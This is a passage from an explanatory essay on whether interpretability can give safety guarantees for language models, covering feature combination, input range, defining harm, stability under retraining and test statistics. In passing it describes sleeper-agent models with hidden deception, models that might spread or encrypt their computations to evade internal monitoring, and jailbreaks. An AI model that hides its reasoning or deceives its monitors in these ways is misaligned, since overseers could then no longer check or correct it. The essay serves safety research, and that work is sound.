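Gao admits that the strictest metrics anyone can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics, and he thinks the field should progress by gradually adopting stricter ones. Descriptions that score zero on a very strict metric can still contain information. But a safety guarantee would require them to be right even in the worst case, and no current method comes close to that for a language model.

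Compact proofs avoid this problem because a wrong explanation can't make them false, but so far researchers can write them only for very small networks.

### Combination

Harmless features can combine into harmful behaviour. A bank's AI assistant might have one feature for a customer's true balance, another for the balance the customer hopes to see, and a third that makes the model state a number confidently, and it might need all three to do its job. Whether it lies depends on which balance the third feature makes it state, and someone who checks the features one at a time won't see that.

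Checking combinations takes far longer than checking single features. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, which would take 14 years to check at a million pairs per second. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take over 140 million years.

Olah hopes that features are organised well enough to avoid most of this work. For example, some language models seem to have neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. A thousand words in 50 languages would take 50,000 such neurons, but a single description with two variables, the word and the language, could cover all of them. He also thinks that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, which they could settle mathematically if the circuits are small enough.

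Others doubt that working upwards from small parts is practical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that individual components reveal far less than how they are organised. Someone who defends the safety argument can agree, since the combination premise is about organisation. But the rule for combining parts would have to account for units that compensate for one another and keep small errors from growing as they pass through the layers. Gross and colleagues have a proven rule of this kind, but only for networks with a single attention head.

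### Range

A description can be right for the inputs that researchers examined and wrong for others. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron had a clear pattern. When the researchers switched to another collection of text, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences, which did not fit that pattern. Google DeepMind spent months finding the units that its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but these units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

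In the discussion of Gao's essay, a mathematician asked whether a network might be explainable on each of many small sets of inputs but never on all inputs at once. This would disappoint anyone who wants to understand the network, but it wouldn't necessarily rule out a guarantee. If every possible input belonged to at least one set, and researchers could prove for each set that the harmful behaviour can't occur, the proofs together would cover every input. Leaving no gaps is hard, though, because the regions that verifiers can handle, such as all images very close to one photograph, leave almost every input uncovered.

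Developers could also narrow the range by having the system check each input as it arrives. If the descriptions left too much of the network's activity unexplained, the system would refuse or give some other safe response. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar fallback for when a safeguard stops working. The check might have caught the request for malware in scrambled spelling, because the graph at the scrambled words was almost all error. It would probably also turn away many harmless but unusual requests, and it would miss any input on which the descriptions seemed to account for the network's activity but were wrong.

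### What clean tests can rule out

Testing a large random sample is much easier than proving something about every input, but it can't rule out rare failures. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each use, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 10,000 tests and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, that probability is about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would lead to about 300,000 failures.

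In general, $n$ tests without a failure rule out rates above roughly $3/n$.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or zero. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that each failure is independent of the others, and that the testers recognise every failure. People who want to misuse a model don't choose their requests at random. Amodei notes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and that at present the only way to find one is by trying.

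Explanations tested only on samples have the same limitation. If a description correctly predicts the network's behaviour on 10,000 random inputs, it could still be wrong on 3 in 10,000 of all inputs, and the harmful behaviour could be among those exceptions. Testing the network's outputs directly on the same sample would have limited the possible rate of harm just as tightly. To do better, researchers need a reason to think that the explanation holds on inputs they haven't tried.

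Even a partial proof would help. Suppose someone proves that a failure is impossible on 99.9% of uses, then finds no failures in 10,000 random tests of the remaining 0.1%. The failure rate within that 0.1% is then at most about 3 in 10,000, which means at most about 300 failures per billion uses overall. Without the proof, the same number of clean tests, sampled from all uses, would only lower the limit to about 300,000 per billion. The improvement depends on the proof being correct and on being able to sample randomly from the uses it doesn't cover.

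### Definition

Proving that a network never lies requires a definition of lying that researchers can apply to its activations. Olah thinks the task might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures matter, but says it's very unclear how to define them.

Lying, at least, seems to depend partly on what a model represents internally. A model that gives the wrong date for a meeting has made a mistake if it represents that date as true, but it may have lied if it represents another date as true. However, a model that writes dialogue for a dishonest character also produces statements that it represents as false, so a definition of lying would have to exclude fiction, and probably a lot else.

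Other harms depend on facts outside the network. A model that explains how to reset a password may be helping an employee or a thief. If both type the same request, the activations are identical, so no definition of harm based only on the network's internals can separate the two cases. Barez and colleagues add that understanding the circuits behind a model's refusals doesn't reveal what the model ought to value.

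One solution is to rule out a narrower behaviour that people can define, such as explaining how to reset a password before an identity check has succeeded. Another is the Alignment Research Center's proposal to have a second program check the outputs for catastrophes. This removes the need to define harm in terms of the network's internals, but the combination rule then has to predict complete outputs, and the second program has to detect every catastrophe.

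### Stability

Developers often continue training a model after testing it. According to Barez and colleagues, further training on an unrelated task can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed. A model's abilities can also change while its weights stay the same. For example, a developer might keep dangerous information out of the training data, but the model could still find it through an online search tool.

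In principle, researchers can repeat the analysis whenever the weights change and treat whatever a tool returns as another input. But counting tool results as inputs makes the range premise harder to satisfy, because they can include anything the model might read online.

Using interpretability might also change the network. If developers train a model based on internal signs of bad behaviour, the model may come to behave just as badly without showing those signs. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models might learn to spread a computation across many components or hide information among other representations. A commenter on Gao's essay suggests that an AI system might encrypt its thoughts.

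Another commenter thinks that understanding a network fully may be more robust to this problem than watching for a few signals, and may let developers correct the cause. One reason to agree is that a complete analysis would reveal a hidden computation as activity that no description accounts for, even if nobody could tell what it was doing, whereas someone watching only a few features would see nothing unusual.

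### Claims that need fewer premises

Many useful claims about safety are weaker than a guarantee, and some need hardly any of the six premises.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model has this fault | A way to reproduce the fault |
| The model doesn't use this known mechanism | All six premises, but only for this mechanism |
| The model is less likely to have this fault than we thought | A method that finds such faults more often than it raises false alarms |

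Finding a fault is easiest because the explanation only has to suggest where to look. If the model then misbehaves as predicted, the fault is real even if the explanation was partly wrong. Amodei describes an auditing exercise at Anthropic in which several teams found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model, and some of the teams made productive use of interpretability tools. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on "sleeper agents", models whose deceptive behaviour researchers could detect from activations even though standard tests of the models' outputs missed it.

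Ruling out a known mechanism is harder, because researchers have to know every route by which it could work, including backups. Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what an analysis covered. For instance, researchers could report that there was no deception circuit among the 10% of units and connections with the highest attribution scores, rather than that the model has none.

Barez and colleagues also describe PISCES, a method meant to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen topic. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the topic, identifies the MLP weights that write to those features, and edits these weights to reverse the features' contributions. PISCES reduced accuracy on the chosen topics to near chance while preserving the models' general abilities. But Barez and colleagues warn that such methods may leave some of the knowledge accessible through certain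 prompts, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Interpretability can also add one line of evidence to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a certain fault, and an internal scan detects that fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the probability of the fault drops to 1.1%. If a separate test of the model's behaviour, which catches the fault 80% of the time, also finds nothing, the probability drops to about 0.2%.

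This assumes that the two methods fail independently. If the behavioural test catches only faults that the scan would also have caught, the probability stays at 1.1%. Olah raises a related concern about using AI systems to do interpretability work. If the system doing the audit is untrustworthy, he thinks many ways of working around this would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

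### Whether full understanding is worth pursuing

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for the strong argument. Gao thinks they should. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, and he thinks mechanistic understanding could do the same, especially when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

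As evidence of progress, Gao points out that his group's weight-sparse circuits explain behaviours roughly as complex as the one explained by the circuit for names, but with about half a dozen much smaller units instead of more than two dozen attention heads. He accepts that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret. His next goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He presents all this as his own opinion, not the view of OpenAI's interpretability team.

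A commenter replying to Gao's essay considers three things that full understanding might mean. The first is being able to answer any question about the model, but a model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in their head. The second is being able to answer any one question given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. The third is being able to give a good informal argument. The commenter was once more optimistic about this, but now thinks that self-repair and "negative heads", such as those that suppress copying, make such an argument hard in practice as well as in theory.

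For example, researchers might correctly describe the head that contributes most to a dangerous answer, remove it, and find that the model still gives that answer. One reply to the commenter is that a program could hold all the detail instead of a person, as in the Alignment Research Center's approach.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the study of self-repair in ordinary text, has also become pessimistic about full understanding. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda doesn't see how researchers could learn to read AI systems' thoughts deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. He also thinks no single approach will guarantee that such systems have the right goals.

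Nanda and his colleagues therefore argued in 2025 for pragmatic work, in which researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method does best on that task, whether or not it looks inside the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of auditing experiments, where finding a planted goal is practice for finding one that arises by itself. Such work supports the weaker claims above but doesn't aim for a guarantee. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers have to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. The concern is reasonable, because a method can do well on the stand-in task and still fail on the safety problem.

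Amodei is more optimistic than Nanda, but his main goal is also weaker than a guarantee. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025, he said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Even a very good scan would miss things. If a model has ten independent faults and the scan has a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is only about 35%.

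Amodei also hopes researchers might one day systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), which would require the range premise. Like Nanda, he worries that there may not be enough time, since he thought extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. But he concludes that companies, universities and governments should put more effort into interpretability, and that US export controls on chips could give researchers more time to develop it.

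### Starting from the top instead

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers are starting at the wrong level. They see AI models as complex systems like the weather or the mind, in which very many parts affect one another weakly. Meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a description short enough for a person to grasp could capture its behaviour. A summary would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

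They also judge the field by its record. Saliency maps, an early method, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so those maps can't have shown what the network had learned. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to similar criticism with a list of successes. For example, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated sequences led to better designs for another type of language model. But most of these successes are improvements in performance, so they don't show that the field can support claims about safety.

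Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, instead of building up from neurons and circuits. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Hendrycks and Hiscott see it as closer to an MRI scan, which shows which areas of the brain are active but doesn't trace individual thoughts.

Olah gives a reason to be careful about working from the top down. An image classifier may detect dog heads in one layer using detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before. Someone who searches the earlier layer for a dog detector will seem to find one, because the snout, fur and eye detectors together predict a dog's head very well. Olah accepts that people will eventually work with larger structures, but he wants to be able to check them against the small parts. He compares this to physics,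 where the ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses, and a theory of molecules can predict when that will happen.

The objection about short descriptions, like Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go, applies to whole networks, but a safety claim concerns only one property. A million-line program may have no useful summary, but one can still show that it never deletes a file by checking that none of its instructions could. This works because the program's text is complete and each instruction has an exact meaning. A similar check on a neural network would require the coverage and accuracy premises to hold, at least for whatever could produce the forbidden behaviour.

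Studying larger patterns doesn't remove the problem of untested inputs. A pattern of activity that identifies dishonest answers in random tests might fail much more often when a model is under pressure to hide its dishonesty.
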